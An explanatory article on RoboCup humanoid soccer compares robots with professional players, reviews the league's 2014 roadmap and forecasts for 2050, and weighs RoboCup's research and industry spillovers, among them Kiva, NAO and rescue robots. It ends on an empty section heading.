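Hasselbring and colleagues report that B-Human played a second eleven-a-side demonstration in Beijing in August, against a team called HTWhIRLK. The name suggests a joint team from Leipzig and Amsterdam, whose own team is called whIRLwind. Small teams are still the norm. Humanoids played three a side at a Chinese RoboCup tournament in Hangzhou on 18 October, according to CRI's *Humanoidni roboti odmerili snage u fudbalskom duelu* (2026).

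Some of the scores show how weak much of the opposition still is. B-Human won its 30-minute semi-final at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games 24–0, an average of one goal every 75 seconds. In Incheon, many of its opponents had used the movements that came with the robot, while B-Human had trained its own.

Even good teams made elementary mistakes. UT Austin Villa, from the University of Texas, finished fourth of the 22 teams in the Large Division. The team explains in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (Irving, 2026) that its robots had trouble working out where they were and finding the ball because the pitch was much bigger than the one in its laboratory. The striker took so long to line up its shots that defenders had time to block them. At indirect free kicks, the robot repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate when it had none on the field.

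### Robots and professionals compared

Professional teams commonly play on a pitch of 105 by 68 m, or 7,140 square metres. That is about 23 times the area of the robots' largest field, which is 308 square metres. Each of the 22 professionals has an average of about 325 square metres, more than all 22 robots had together.

The robots' field is 22 m long, which is short even for their height. A 105 m pitch for players 1.8 m tall, scaled down for players 95 cm tall, would be about 55 m long.

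The other differences are also large. The figures for professionals below are approximate.

| | Humanoid soccer robots, 2026 | Professional players |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 2 m/s (B-Human's K1) | 10 m/s |
| Hard shot | 13 m/s (laboratory record) | 30 m/s |
| Match length | 20 or 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Players per team | 3 to 7; 11 in demonstrations | 11 |
| Goal | Up to about 3 × 2 m | 7.32 × 2.44 m |
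| Ball in the air | B-Human's robots can't track it | Routine |
| Physical contact | Robots often fall | Players stay up through most of it |

At 2 m/s, a K1 would need more than 50 seconds to run the length of a professional pitch, while a fast winger needs about 12.

#### Running

This gap in speed no longer applies to all humanoid robots. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, the winner of the 100 metres took 21.50 seconds. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reported that the winner on 26 August 2026 took 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. The robot, a model named Tiangong Ultra, averaged 11.6 m/s.

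Robots can also keep up a high speed. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) lists a time of 2 minutes 21.64 seconds for 1,500 metres, more than a minute faster than the human record. That robot averaged 10.6 m/s, slightly faster than Bolt's average in his record sprint. In April, a robot from the phone company Honor had run a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to Carveth's *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19*. It averaged about 7 m/s over 21 km, roughly twice the distance a professional footballer covers in a match.

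These results weaken Rojas and colleagues' earlier concern that energy would hold robots back longer than vision or teamwork would. Motors and batteries can now move a humanoid faster than any soccer player, at least in a straight line.

But a soccer player rarely runs 100 metres in a straight line. Players stop, turn and set off again hundreds of times in a match, often while watching a ball behind them. The robot sprinters were bad at stopping. Several, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after crossing the line. Staff sprayed the ones that were sparking with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. The sprinting and soccer robots are also different machines with different software, and no robot has yet shown both abilities.

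#### Kicking

The strongest shot in the table comes from RoboNaldo, the full-size humanoid that learned from recordings of human kicks. A ball's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a shot at 30 m/s has about five times as much energy as one at 13 m/s.

Accuracy also varies a lot. At a penalty contest in Shanghai in June 2026, humanoids trained on videos of human players took turns as striker and goalkeeper, kicking autonomously. Chen (2026) reports in *科技盛会上的人形机器人“世界杯”* that one shot rolled towards a referee at the side of the pitch, another narrowly missed the post, and one robot tripped over the ball. Li Lei, who runs a robotics company in Hangzhou, thought that a robot might rival a professional at a single kick but that a match would be far harder because it requires countless decisions. His claim about matches is better supported than his claim about single kicks.

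#### Lasting a whole match

A professional match lasts 90 minutes, three times as long as the longest of B-Human's official matches in 2026, and the ball is in play for about 60 per cent of that time, or 54 minutes. The 2026 rules in Beijing banned external power and gave teams a five-minute break after 15 minutes (Wei, 2026, *机器人运动会探营｜世界杯后，轮到机器人在绿茵场上“较劲”了*). Robots therefore had to carry enough energy for 15 minutes at a time, compared with 45 minutes under FIFA's rules. The half-marathon suggests that running time alone won't be the obstacle for long, but soccer robots also have to run their cameras and computers, get up from falls and keep their motors from overheating.

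#### High balls and collisions

Dealing with balls in the air may be the robots' most serious weakness. A long pass or a corner kick spends most of its flight above their heads. Human opponents would need almost no tactics beyond lifting the ball over the robots and running after it.

Robots also struggle with physical contact. At the 2025 Games in Beijing, they collided and fell so often that people joked about it online. Wei reported that officials expected fewer pile-ups in 2026 because the robots and their software had improved. Referees could show a yellow card or send a robot off for deliberately ramming an opponent or blocking its camera. FIFA's rules, by contrast, allow a fair shoulder charge, and a robot that falls whenever an opponent leans on it would keep losing the ball. RoboCup Humanoid League's *RoboCup Soccer*, a later plan for the league, requires robots to recover from pushes,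 because faster robots and bigger teams lead to more collisions.

### Matches against people

Wheeled robots already play against people. Every year the champion of the middle-size league plays a human team. Robots in this league play on a larger field than the humanoids do. The MSL Technical Committee's *Middle Size Robot League Roadmap for Rules and Regulations* (2025) proposed extending these matches to every team.

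Under the plan, each team would play one match against people in 2026. The score would not count, but the committee would penalise a team whose robots were too unsafe or unreliable to play. The people would wear safety gear. To keep the match interesting, the committee could limit the number of people, shorten the match or ban a human goalkeeper. In 2027, robots would face people in half of their first-round matches, and the scores would count towards the rankings. The human players would come from the rival teams, so the robots would mostly play engineers and students.

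A win in such a match would be a real advance, but it would be little evidence that robots could beat professionals. The league also still makes the game easier for its robots. It has used a yellow ball on a carpet, and it once abandoned a challenge with other balls because no team succeeded. The committee planned to begin in 2026 to choose the ball at random from a set of five, and in 2027 to lay short artificial turf on a test field to test how well the robots' wheels work on it.

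The committee wants robots to use wheels and Wi-Fi until they can play an attractive, even game against people, and only then to add human limits. The humanoid league, by contrast, began with human-shaped bodies and accepted poor soccer. Engineers can learn about playing against people from wheeled robots decades before humanoids are fast enough, though the wheeled robots' solutions for moving and turning won't carry over to legs. The experiment may be short, because the trustees' plan would make 2027 the middle-size league's last year at the international event.

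### What would count as a fair match?

FIFA's rules say nothing about robots, so someone will have to settle several questions before a match can take place.

One open question is how humanlike the robots must be. According to *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (2023), many people think a fair match requires humanlike movement, senses and communication. The Humanoid Soccer League's rules already cover body proportions and senses, but a robot with human proportions could still run at 11.6 m/s without tiring. The organisers could cap speed and strength at the level of the best athletes, or they could allow any performance a human-shaped machine can reach.

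Capping the robots' speed would make the match a better test of the abilities that interested RoboCup's founders. Deep Blue's win counted even though it didn't have to calculate at human speed, but a soccer team that outran everyone could win with mediocre passing and no tactics.

Radio is a similar problem. The Humanoid Soccer League lets each team send up to 12,000 messages a match, or ten a second over 20 minutes. Human players shout and point, and the official rules of soccer forbid them to use electronic communication equipment. On a strict reading, the same ban would apply to robots, so a team whose members constantly radio their positions to each other would need a new way to coordinate.

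The robots also depend on radio to follow the referee. In 2026 they were supposed to listen for the whistle at kick-offs and penalties, but a computer beside the field sent the same signal ten seconds later, according to the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League. A robot that missed the whistle would therefore lose ten seconds, which would be long enough to concede a goal against professionals.

Safety could stop the match altogether. The energy of a moving body is

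E = ½ × m × v²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 20 kg robot at 2 m/s has 40 joules. An 80 kg robot, the heaviest that the league allows, would have 4,000 joules at a professional's top speed of 10 m/s, which is 100 times as much. A human player of that weight has the same energy, but people are softer than metal and usually try to avoid hurting each other. The Next Web notes that robots with very hard kicks have already injured bystanders at other events.

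Organisers can test a robot's safety in a laboratory, but they have less control during a match. *The Human in the Loop* points out that researchers usually develop how robots interact with people in controlled environments, and know much less about what happens when no technician can step in. World Cup winners are also among the world's most valuable athletes, so their clubs and insurers would have to agree to the match, however good the robots were at soccer.

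### The 2014 roadmap

The Humanoid League once drew up a timetable for getting to 2050. RoboCup Humanoid League's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014) set out large changes every five years:

| Year | Minimum robot height | Pitch length | Players per team | Minutes per half | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 cm | 10 m | 4 | 10 | None |
| 2020 | 60 cm | 20 m | 6 | 20 | None |
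| 2025 | 80 cm | 30 m | 6 | 25 | None |
| 2030 | 100 cm | 50 m | 8 | 30 | Amateurs |
| 2035 | 120 cm | 70 m | 8 | 35 | Junior champions |
| 2040 | 140 cm | 90–120 m | 11 | 45 | A human team in every match |

By 2040 the robots would play outdoors on grass under all of FIFA's rules, leaving them ten years to become good enough to beat the champions.

The league is behind this schedule in most respects. Its largest field in 2026 was 22 m long, close to the target for 2020, and its halves of 10 or 15 minutes are shorter than the 2020 target. The committee expected all robots to compete in a single size class by 2020, but there are still three. It also listed jumping and heading as challenges for 2025, but the best teams that year could not yet track a ball in the air.

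Robots are ahead of the roadmap in a few ways. Two teams played eleven a side 14 years early, though only as a demonstration on a small field. The roadmap's technical challenges also included outrunning the president of RoboCup by 2030 and an Olympic champion by 2040. The robot sprinters in Beijing have already met the second challenge, and presumably the first. The committee had expected playing ability and athletic ability to develop together, but running has improved faster than playing.

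The next test of the schedule is in 2030, when humanoids at least a metre tall would have to play a competitive match against amateurs, with two 30-minute halves on a pitch 50 m long. The committee suggested its own members as the first opponents. Within four years, the robots would have to play on a pitch more than twice as long as the one in Beijing, in halves twice as long, and be safe around people.

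### Forecasts for 2050

RoboCup's leaders are more confident than its founders, who spoke of the goal taking decades or even centuries. After the match in Incheon, Ubbo Visser, the Federation's president, said that new robot bodies and AI had put humanoid soccer "on another level", and the RoboCup Federation called the event a huge step towards the 2050 goal. The match was a step forward in coordination and in the supply of reliable robots, since fielding 22 humanoids at once would have been very hard a few years earlier. It didn't show that robots can play on a large pitch or against people.

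Daniel Lee, a roboticist then at the University of Pennsylvania, gave an earlier date. In 2014, Smithsonian magazine reported Lee's prediction that "maybe in 20 years", or about 2034, robots could play against the best World Cup teams, though Lee didn't promise a win. Lee compared the robots of the time to five-year-olds and thought they lagged behind people mainly in the physical part of the game. With eight years left, the forecast looks too optimistic unless progress in soccer speeds up as much as progress in running has.

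Chen Meiru, a referee official at the 2026 Games in Beijing, told reporters that anyone expecting robot soccer to look like a World Cup match might be disappointed, and compared its progress to a baby learning to walk and growing up to play youth soccer. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that the true measure of humanoids would be hours of autonomous work in warehouses and factories. Hurst was questioning whether sports results matter and made no prediction about soccer.

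Soccer robots still need better bodies as well as better software to beat the World Cup champions. The Next Web still sees an enormous gap but argues that the hard problem is now the robot's brain rather than its body, and that the brain is improving fastest. Sprinting robots have shown that a humanoid body can be fast enough, but the robots that play soccer are still slow, short and weak at kicking. Nobody has built a body that combines a sprinter's speed with quick turns, a professional's shot and safe contact with people. The software also has unsolved problems, such as dealing with high balls and avoiding free kicks that no teammate is in place to receive.

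The main reason for optimism is that robots can catch up with humans quickly once companies work on a skill. In August 2025, the best humanoid took more than twice as long as Bolt to run 100 metres, and a year later one beat his record by almost a second. Simulated training, cheap standard robots and growing investment could bring similar progress in turning, kicking and heading, and 24 years is a long time at that pace. However, a sprint is a much narrower task than a match, and the time to beat is fixed, whereas World Cup champions would study the robots and repeatedly exploit their weaknesses.

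The 2050 goal is therefore much more plausible than it was in 1997, but the evidence doesn't support a precise date. Forecasters would learn more from an even match against ordinary adult amateurs on a large pitch than from another sprint record.

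## What has RoboCup given to research and industry?

RoboCup's founders expected its practical value to come from spillovers, meaning results that people use outside the contest, rather than from the soccer-playing robots themselves. Supporters still claim large spillovers. In the World Economic Forum's *Robot football*, for instance, experts link progress in robot soccer to self-driving cars and care robots, but they don't name a car or a care robot that uses anything developed for the contest. There should be some definite examples after almost 30 years, and a few do exist.

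### Kiva's warehouse robots

The example that sold for the most is Kiva Systems, an American maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012. Kitano writes in his slides *Essence of Moonshot Project* that Kiva "was set up to use football robot technology for warehouse management".

A Kiva robot is a squat machine that drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the items for an order. In an ordinary warehouse, the worker walks to the shelves. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes a warehouse in Pennsylvania where the office-supply company Staples installed 30 robots in 2006 and soon had more than 150. Workers there filled orders more than twice as fast as those using the old conveyors. Amazon kept building warehouse robots after it bought Kiva, and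 by mid-2025 had deployed a million of them, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025).

Kiva's founders describe the company's origin differently from Kitano. They trace it to Webvan, an online grocer that went bankrupt in 2001, where Mick Mountz worked on distribution. Mountz told MIT Technology Review that existing warehouse equipment was built to bring in pallets and send out cases, not to pick individual orders (*Mick Mountz '87*, 2013). *Kiva Systems Founders Share Company's Story at Robotics Invest Event in Boston* (Contreras, 2023) reports a calculation he made at the time. Picking and packing accounted for 70 per cent of the cost of running the fulfilment centre, and the workers who did it spent 70 per cent of their time walking, so Webvan was spending about half the centre's budget on walking (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Mountz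 decided that robots should bring the goods to the workers.

Mountz only then looked for someone who could build the robots. He recruited his former roommate Peter Wurman, a computer scientist, and Raffaello D'Andrea, who had founded Cornell University's robot soccer team. Two accounts of how Mountz found D'Andrea may both be true. In U of T Engineering's *Making the entrepreneurial leap*, D'Andrea recalled that Mountz had found videos of the soccer robots online. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *2022 NIHF Inductee Mick Mountz* says that a colleague referred Mountz to D'Andrea.

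D'Andrea's Cornell team competed in the small-size league for five years and won the world championship four times, including in its first year, 1999. When people asked him then what the practical use was, he said he didn't really know. In Robohub's *Academic and industry collaboration (Part 4)* (2014), he said that Kiva had not come directly from his research, but that he had taken knowledge, experience and "architectures" from RoboCup to Kiva.

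An architecture here is a way of dividing a system into parts. The two systems do have a similar outline, since both coordinate many small wheeled robots in a space that the engineers control. They differ in most other ways:

| | Small-size soccer | Kiva warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Five a side | Often hundreds |
| Finding positions | Camera above the pitch | Marks on the floor |
| Opponents | Another team | None |
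| Teamwork | Robots pass to each other | Each robot does its job alone |
| Control | A computer beside the pitch commands the whole team | A central program assigns jobs; a program for each robot plans its route |

Kiva's robots hardly needed the teamwork that makes soccer difficult. Mountz pointed out in MIT MechE's *Alumni Spotlight* that if one robot in a hundred fails, the other 99 keep running. The software planned routes with A*, a standard method from 1968 for finding the shortest path through a network. The harder problem was deciding which worker should get an order, which shelves to fetch and where to park them afterwards, and soccer has little like it. For example, the software kept popular products near the workers and slow sellers at the back.

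Wurman and colleagues described many of their techniques as textbook ones and never mentioned RoboCup, although they were writing for AI researchers, who would have known about it. They gave researchers a new problem in return by releasing AlphabetSoup, a simulated warehouse in which robots fetch letter tiles to spell words.

RoboCup's clearest contribution to Kiva was people. The company was set up to stop people walking around warehouses, but one of its founders and some of its engineers came from robot soccer. D'Andrea said that many of the first employees were former members of the Cornell team, who had learned to combine mechanical, electrical and software work under tight deadlines. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Pack and Play*, a former intern estimates that when Kiva had 30 employees, about half came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a third from Cornell. By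 2012 only a dozen or so of its roughly 300 employees were Cornell graduates. Nobody says how many of the Cornell graduates had worked on robot soccer. The magazine calls the soccer robots "spiritual ancestors, if not their direct technical progenitors", which is more accurate than Kitano's account.

### The NAO robot

RoboCup had a more direct effect on NAO, a humanoid about 58 cm tall made by the French company Aldebaran. Sony had stopped making the AIBO robot dog, so the four-legged league needed a new robot. In August 2007 the RoboCup Federation chose NAO for at least two years and renamed the league the Standard Platform League. Make (2007) called the choice curious because Aldebaran hadn't yet shipped a product.

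The league was a small customer. Bowdoin RoboCup's *Four-Legged League Chooses Humanoid Robot, Changes name to Standard Platform League* (2007) reproduces an email telling teams that a package of four robots would cost €11,000 and that perhaps eight teams would use NAO in 2008. Eight packages would have brought in €88,000 before tax. The endorsement was probably worth much more. In January 2008, Aldebaran Robotics (2008) announced that it had raised €5 million from investors, and called RoboCup's decision an important milestone towards making NAO the benchmark robot in its market. The announcement doesn't prove that investors cared about soccer, since a company seeking publicity would mention its best news anyway.

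By April 2011 Aldebaran had delivered over 1,300 NAO robots to academics and enthusiasts in more than 40 countries, according to ECHORD's *Aldebaran Robotics*. Total sales eventually reached about 20,000. Even if 24 soccer teams had each bought 20 robots over the years, they would have accounted for less than 3 per cent of total sales.

Most of the other robots did quite different work. *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research* (Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues, 2021) reviews 288 papers that mention both NAO and human-robot interaction. The review drew them from 452 search results in a large database, leaving out short, irrelevant, repeated and inaccessible papers. Researchers had used the robot as a tutor, an assistant in autism therapy and a companion for older people, among other roles.

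Robohub's *Happy Birthday Nao!*, by the same researchers, credits RoboCup with advances in NAO's walking and vision. It also gives other reasons for the robot's spread, including education discounts, an online developer community and Aldebaran's part in large European research projects. In the studies, NAO mostly talked and gestured, so a faster walk or a better ball detector would have made little difference. RoboCup helped Aldebaran get started and gave it demanding early users, but it didn't create the robot or most of the demand for it.

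The Standard Platform League also came to depend on Aldebaran. The company went into receivership in June 2025, and a Chinese company, Maxvision, bought its main assets the next month, as The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025) describes. TU Dortmund, which has a team in the league, gave the insolvency as one reason the league couldn't continue in its old form, which was part of the background to the 2026 merger.

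### Rescue robots

RoboCup's rescue leagues have a practical purpose. Japanese researchers, including Satoshi Tadokoro, started them after an earthquake in Kobe killed more than 6,000 people in 1995. Teams send robots to look for simulated victims in an arena that resembles a collapsed building.

Soccer robots can't simply switch to rescue work. According to *How football playing robots have the future of artificial intelligence* (2010), a press release about a review by the Australian computer scientist Claude Sammut, a soccer robot knows the layout of the pitch in advance, but a rescue robot has to map its surroundings as it explores. The press release says soccer is driving technology that rescuers can use, but its evidence comes from the rescue contest, not a real disaster.

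The best real-world example is Quince, a tracked robot from the Chiba Institute of Technology and Tohoku University. Its developers had entered an earlier robot, Kenaf, in RoboCup's rescue league, which tested how well it could climb steps and rubble. In June 2011, three months after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, operators sent Quince into one of the reactor buildings to measure radiation and take pictures. Its communication cable failed on a mission that October, and the operators had to leave the robot inside.

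Quince's link to RoboCup is stronger than Kiva's because the same group developed robots for the contest and for disasters. But the Japanese government also paid for rescue-robot research, and Quince needed a lot of extra work before it could enter the plant. The engineers tested its electronics under radiation and fitted the cable because radio would not get through the thick walls. People drove Quince by remote control, so the mission did little to test RoboCup's work on autonomy.

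PackBots, made by the American company iRobot, had no RoboCup background and had entered the reactor buildings in April, two months before Quince. Wurman and colleagues mention that the US military had already used PackBots in Iraq and Afghanistan. iRobot had developed a sturdy remote-controlled robot to meet soldiers' needs, without a soccer or rescue league.

The rescue contest also helped people measure what robots can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology designed arenas with ramps, stairs and uneven blocks, and RoboCup teams tried them out year after year. The institute developed many of these obstacles into standard tests, which let emergency services compare robots before buying one. Teams that failed were useful too, because a test helps a buyer choose only if some robots pass it and others fail.

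### Research on teamwork and learning

Noda, Asada and colleagues wrote in an early survey, *RoboCup as a strategic initiative to advance technologies* (1999), that teams with real robots had mostly worked on practical problems, while simulation teams had focused more on teamwork, predicting what other players would do, and learning by several players at once. Much of RoboCup's best-known research on these subjects started in simulation.

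#### Models of teamwork

Milind Tambe, at the University of Southern California, worked on a general model of teamwork called STEAM. Programmers usually wrote separate rules for each situation that required agents to coordinate, and the team failed when the rules didn't cover what happened. In a simulated helicopter mission, for example, pilots might wait for a scout that the enemy had already shot down.

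STEAM gives the members of a team a shared goal. If one member discovers that the goal has been reached, has become impossible or no longer matters, it must make sure the others know before it stops pursuing the goal. STEAM also compares the drawbacks of sending a message with the risk that the team will lose coordination without it.

Tambe tested STEAM on two kinds of helicopter mission and on simulated soccer. The same rules could be reused in these very different settings, which was good evidence that they were general. But the model came from military simulations and from earlier theories of what it means for people to intend something together, so soccer was a further test of an existing idea.

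#### Layered learning

Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso developed layered learning for simulated soccer in the late 1990s. They thought it was too hard for a program to learn directly which action to take from everything a player senses, so they divided the task into layers and used the result of each layer in the next:

- A neural network learned to intercept a moving ball.
- A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, learned to predict whether a pass would succeed. The players in its training examples used the interception skill from the layer below.
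- A reinforcement learning method learned which teammate to pass to, using the predictions from the decision tree.

Their team won the simulation league in 1998 and 1999, but it also relied on a lot of hand-written code, so the titles aren't a clean test of the method. Other soccer teams adopted the method, including UT Austin Villa, which Stone leads.

Layered learning's influence on later research is harder to establish. Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind also taught their small humanoid separate skills before combining them. But researchers in other areas had long trained programs on simple tasks before hard ones, so layered learning may not have influenced DeepMind's work.

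#### Keepaway

Stone, Richard Sutton and Gregory Kuhlmann used a smaller part of the game in *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (2005). In keepaway, one group of simulated players, the keepers, tries to keep the ball from another group, the takers. In the basic version, three keepers play against two takers in a 20 m by 20 m square. The round ends when a taker wins the ball or the ball leaves the square.

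The researchers programmed basic skills such as passing and moving into space by hand. The keeper with the ball only had to choose whether to hold it or pass to one of the two teammates. It based the choice on 13 distances and angles, and its reward was the time that its side kept the ball. For each choice, the program estimated how much longer possession would last, and corrected the estimate after seeing what happened. In simplified form, the correction is

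new estimate = old estimate + α × (time passed + next estimate − old estimate)

where α sets how quickly the program learns. Suppose a keeper expects a pass to lead to 8 more seconds of possession. The pass takes 2 seconds, and the estimate for what happens next is 9 seconds. Together these make 11 seconds, which is 3 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the estimate for that pass rises from 8 to 8.3 seconds.

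The trained keepers kept possession longer than keepers that always held the ball, chose actions at random or followed a hand-written strategy. The task was a hard test for reinforcement learning at the time because the players' measurements and movements were noisy and all three keepers were learning at the same time.

Researchers from outside RoboCup also worked on keepaway, including Sutton, who was already a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Lisa Torrey, Jude Shavlik and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin used it to study whether a program could apply what it had learned in one game to another, such as one where players try to score. But several of the other researchers who used keepaway were Stone's students, and after 2013 video games became a much more common test for learning programs.

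#### Unfamiliar teammates

In 2010 Stone and three colleagues proposed a problem they called ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never worked with, without agreeing on a plan first, like someone joining a casual game. They suggested comparing two agents at this by placing each in turn in the same randomly chosen teams and measuring how well the teams did.

RoboCup's drop-in challenges tested how well soccer players could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. This idea has spread further than the other results. In 2020, researchers at Google and DeepMind proposed the card game Hanabi as a challenge for AI, and one of the tasks was to play well with unfamiliar partners. RoboCup was a natural place to notice the problem because dozens of groups bring players that can use the same pitch but have never played together.

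### Which way did ideas flow?

The rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 depended on commercial humanoids and on walking and kicking that robots learned in simulation. RoboCup contributed something to both, but probably less than it received from them.

Soccer teams were early to use machine learning to improve how robots walk. In 2004 Nate Kohl and Stone had three AIBOs walk back and forth for about three hours while a program tried small changes to their gait. The result was one of the fastest AIBO walks of its day. However, the program adjusted only a dozen numbers in a walk that people had designed.

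The newer method, training a whole walk in simulation, came to humanoid soccer from outside RoboCup. By 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich had used simulated training to teach a real four-legged robot to run and to get up after a fall, and the chip company Nvidia later released a simulator that could train thousands of robots at once. Spraggett noted that when DeepMind released its soccer robots in April 2023, RoboCup's humanoid teams had not yet made the method work on a real robot. DeepMind had also trained simulated footballers on recordings of human movement. The World Economic Forum counts that work among soccer's contributions to AI, although it didn't depend on the RoboCup contest.

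RoboCup's contribution to the robots' bodies is less clear, and nobody has worked out how much of their design came from soccer. Booster Robotics supplied most of the humanoid teams in 2026. Its chief scientist, Mingguo Zhao, has led Tsinghua University's robot soccer team for many years, so the company has roots in RoboCup. It also uses soccer to attract customers. It runs its own three-a-side tournament and sells its programming tools partly by pointing to the success of school and university teams. But its robots also depend on motors, batteries, cameras and computer chips that other industries developed, and on the large investments in humanoids that followed progress in AI.

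B-Human's victories show that RoboCup both contributes to research and industry and benefits from them. The team combined software from its Standard Platform League years with robots it had bought and a training method that others had developed.

### Papers, people and pupils

According to the World Economic Forum, RoboCup's symposium has produced hundreds of papers, which is plausible given that 68 were accepted in 2004 alone. That total reflects how active researchers were, but judging how much the papers mattered would require counting how often researchers outside RoboCup cited them and comparing the result with the same count for papers from similar laboratories that didn't compete.

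Amirova and colleagues' review of 288 papers doesn't fill this gap, because it covers what people did with NAO and excludes soccer papers that didn't mention human-robot interaction.

The same problem affects claims about careers. D'Andrea, Stone (who became an executive at Sony AI) and Kiva's early employees all took part in RoboCup and had successful careers. But Kitano counts thousands of researchers and hundreds of thousands of young people in RoboCup. Some people in a group that large would have founded companies or risen to senior jobs anyway. A useful study would follow everyone who joined in a given year, including those who left robotics.

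D'Andrea offered a plausible explanation of why the training works. He compared running the soccer team to running a start-up, because both had a clear objective, prototypes to build and a fixed deadline. Students in ordinary university group projects rarely have to make a machine work against another team's in front of a crowd.

The evidence on schoolchildren comes mostly from questionnaires. Elizabeth Sklar, Amy Eguchi and others involved in RoboCupJunior asked pupils and their teachers what the pupils had gained from it. The answers were largely positive and included teamwork as well as programming and engineering. But these surveys generally had no comparison group. Children who spend months building a robot are likely to be keen on robots already, and those who gave up before the tournament were not surveyed. The surveys show that pupils and teachers value the contest, but not whether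 it raises marks or leads more children to study engineering.

A better study would assign places in a school robotics club by lottery when too many children apply, then compare the marks and later subject choices of those who got a place with those who didn't. This would be cheap and fair, and the club wouldn't have to turn away more children than before.

### What would have happened without RoboCup?

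RoboCup's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The second, which economists and statisticians call the counterfactual, cannot be observed, but ignoring it can make a contest seem far more effective than it is.

Students join RoboCup because they like robots, so comparing them with other engineering students can greatly overstate the contest's effect on their careers. Suppose that 40 of 100 former RoboCup students work in robotics five years later, compared with 10 of 100 other engineering students. If 35 of those 40 would have gone into robotics anyway, the contest added five roboticists, while the comparison suggests 30.

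Without RoboCup, another roboticist could probably have done D'Andrea's job at Kiva. Mountz would still have known about the walking Webvan's workers had to do and wanted robots to fetch the shelves. Factories had used driverless vehicles since the 1950s, and an American research project called CentiBots had demonstrated a system of 100 robots by 2004. D'Andrea thought the technology was "just on the cusp" of being ready.

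But Mountz might have taken longer to find one. Cornell's team was unusual because its engineers had already built fleets of small, fast robots together. If that saved Kiva a year, RoboCup deserves credit for a year of progress in warehouse robots, which may be worth a lot of money, but not for the whole $775 million.

Some of this work depended on RoboCup more than the rest. Without RoboCup, Aldebaran would still have had a prototype but would have needed another way to impress laboratories and investors. Tambe would still have had his helicopters. Keepaway and the drop-in challenges are harder to imagine without the contest, because they used its simulator, its robots and its supply of independently written players. Sutton and Stone might still have worked on learning in teams, but with a different game.

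A full account would also include the work that people gave up to take part. A doctoral student who spends months repairing motors and tuning a kick could have spent them on another project, and nobody can know what that project would have produced. Some students might have achieved more elsewhere, though others might never have entered research without the excitement of a tournament.

Researchers could estimate the effect of taking part from the contest's records. RoboCup has often had more applicants than places, and in 2007 the organisers planned a qualification round in case too many teams wanted the first NAOs. A group that barely qualified was probably much like one that barely missed, so comparing their later papers, companies and careers would largely control for talent and enthusiasm. Each league has only a few such near misses a year, so the study would need records from many tournaments.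 It would also have to allow for rejected teams that got in the following year.

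## Does competing to win pull research off course?

The months a student spends on RoboCup are worthwhile if they lead to good research problems, but critics have long doubted that they do. During the 2009 event in Graz, Austria, heise online's *RoboCup-WM* (2009) reported that other scientists feared spectacle was taking precedence over serious research and thought methods developed for soccer had little use elsewhere.

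Participants replied that ordinary conferences also produce plenty of work that nobody uses, and that an elegant algorithm is of little use if it can't run reliably through a week of matches. They added that nobody could quantify the scientific effect of such a long project. This is a weak defence of RoboCup, because if it is true, nobody could show that the effect is large either. Participants accepted that ambition can push a team towards quick, simple fixes that don't advance research.

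### Complaints from competitors

The most detailed criticism came from Anderson and colleagues at the University of Manitoba, who had years of experience taking part in robot contests. One of them, Jacky Baltes, was running the humanoid events of both RoboCup and FIRA, a smaller rival organisation, when heise interviewed participants in Graz.

Detailed rules may defeat the purpose of a contest. In humanoid soccer, large feet make a robot more stable, a camera on the foot makes it easier to line up with the ball, and a big robot covers the ground faster. Organisers have to write rules about such design choices to keep the game fair, and teams then look for advantages that the rules don't cover. Teams can end up with machines that suit only one set of rules, which is much like the problem contests were supposed to solve, that of robots that worked only in a carefully arranged laboratory.

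Anderson and colleagues argued that teams preferred specialized hardware to good AI because hardware is easier to develop. They thought every soccer league had this problem to some degree, but their main example was the small-size league. Its teams depended on fast wheels that could drive in any direction, kickers that shot the ball at great speed from anywhere on the pitch, and dribbling bars that brushed the ball from above to keep it with the robot. Some teams developed special rubber mixtures to help their robots accelerate. Anderson and colleagues gave examples rather than measurements, but there is some evidence from the middle-size league, where the Freiburg team credited a new kicking device with much of the increase in its shots between 1999 and 2000.

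The rescue league had a similar problem. In 2005 a team could multiply its score by detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. A human operator could spot the victim through the robot's camera, then use its heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors to report the same person again. The rule had some merit, because rescuers would like to know whether someone in the rubble is warm and breathing. But confirming a known victim takes much less intelligence than finding a hidden one, and the rule favoured teams that could afford more sensors.

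Anderson and colleagues expected kickers to stay in the small-size league for good, partly because the public enjoys fast matches. Their other example of spectacle is weaker. They wrote that RoboCup kept using Sony's AIBO long after production ended, in part because people found the robot dogs cute. But RoboCup chose a successor in 2007, a year after Sony stopped making AIBO, and teams also had a good financial reason to keep using robots they already owned.

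They also saw advantages in contests. A researcher can leave a failed experiment out of a paper, but everyone at a match can see a robot that doesn't move. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019) made use of this in *RoboCup@Home*, a study of RoboCup's household league, by comparing what teams claimed in their papers with what their robots did at the event.

### What winning cost one team

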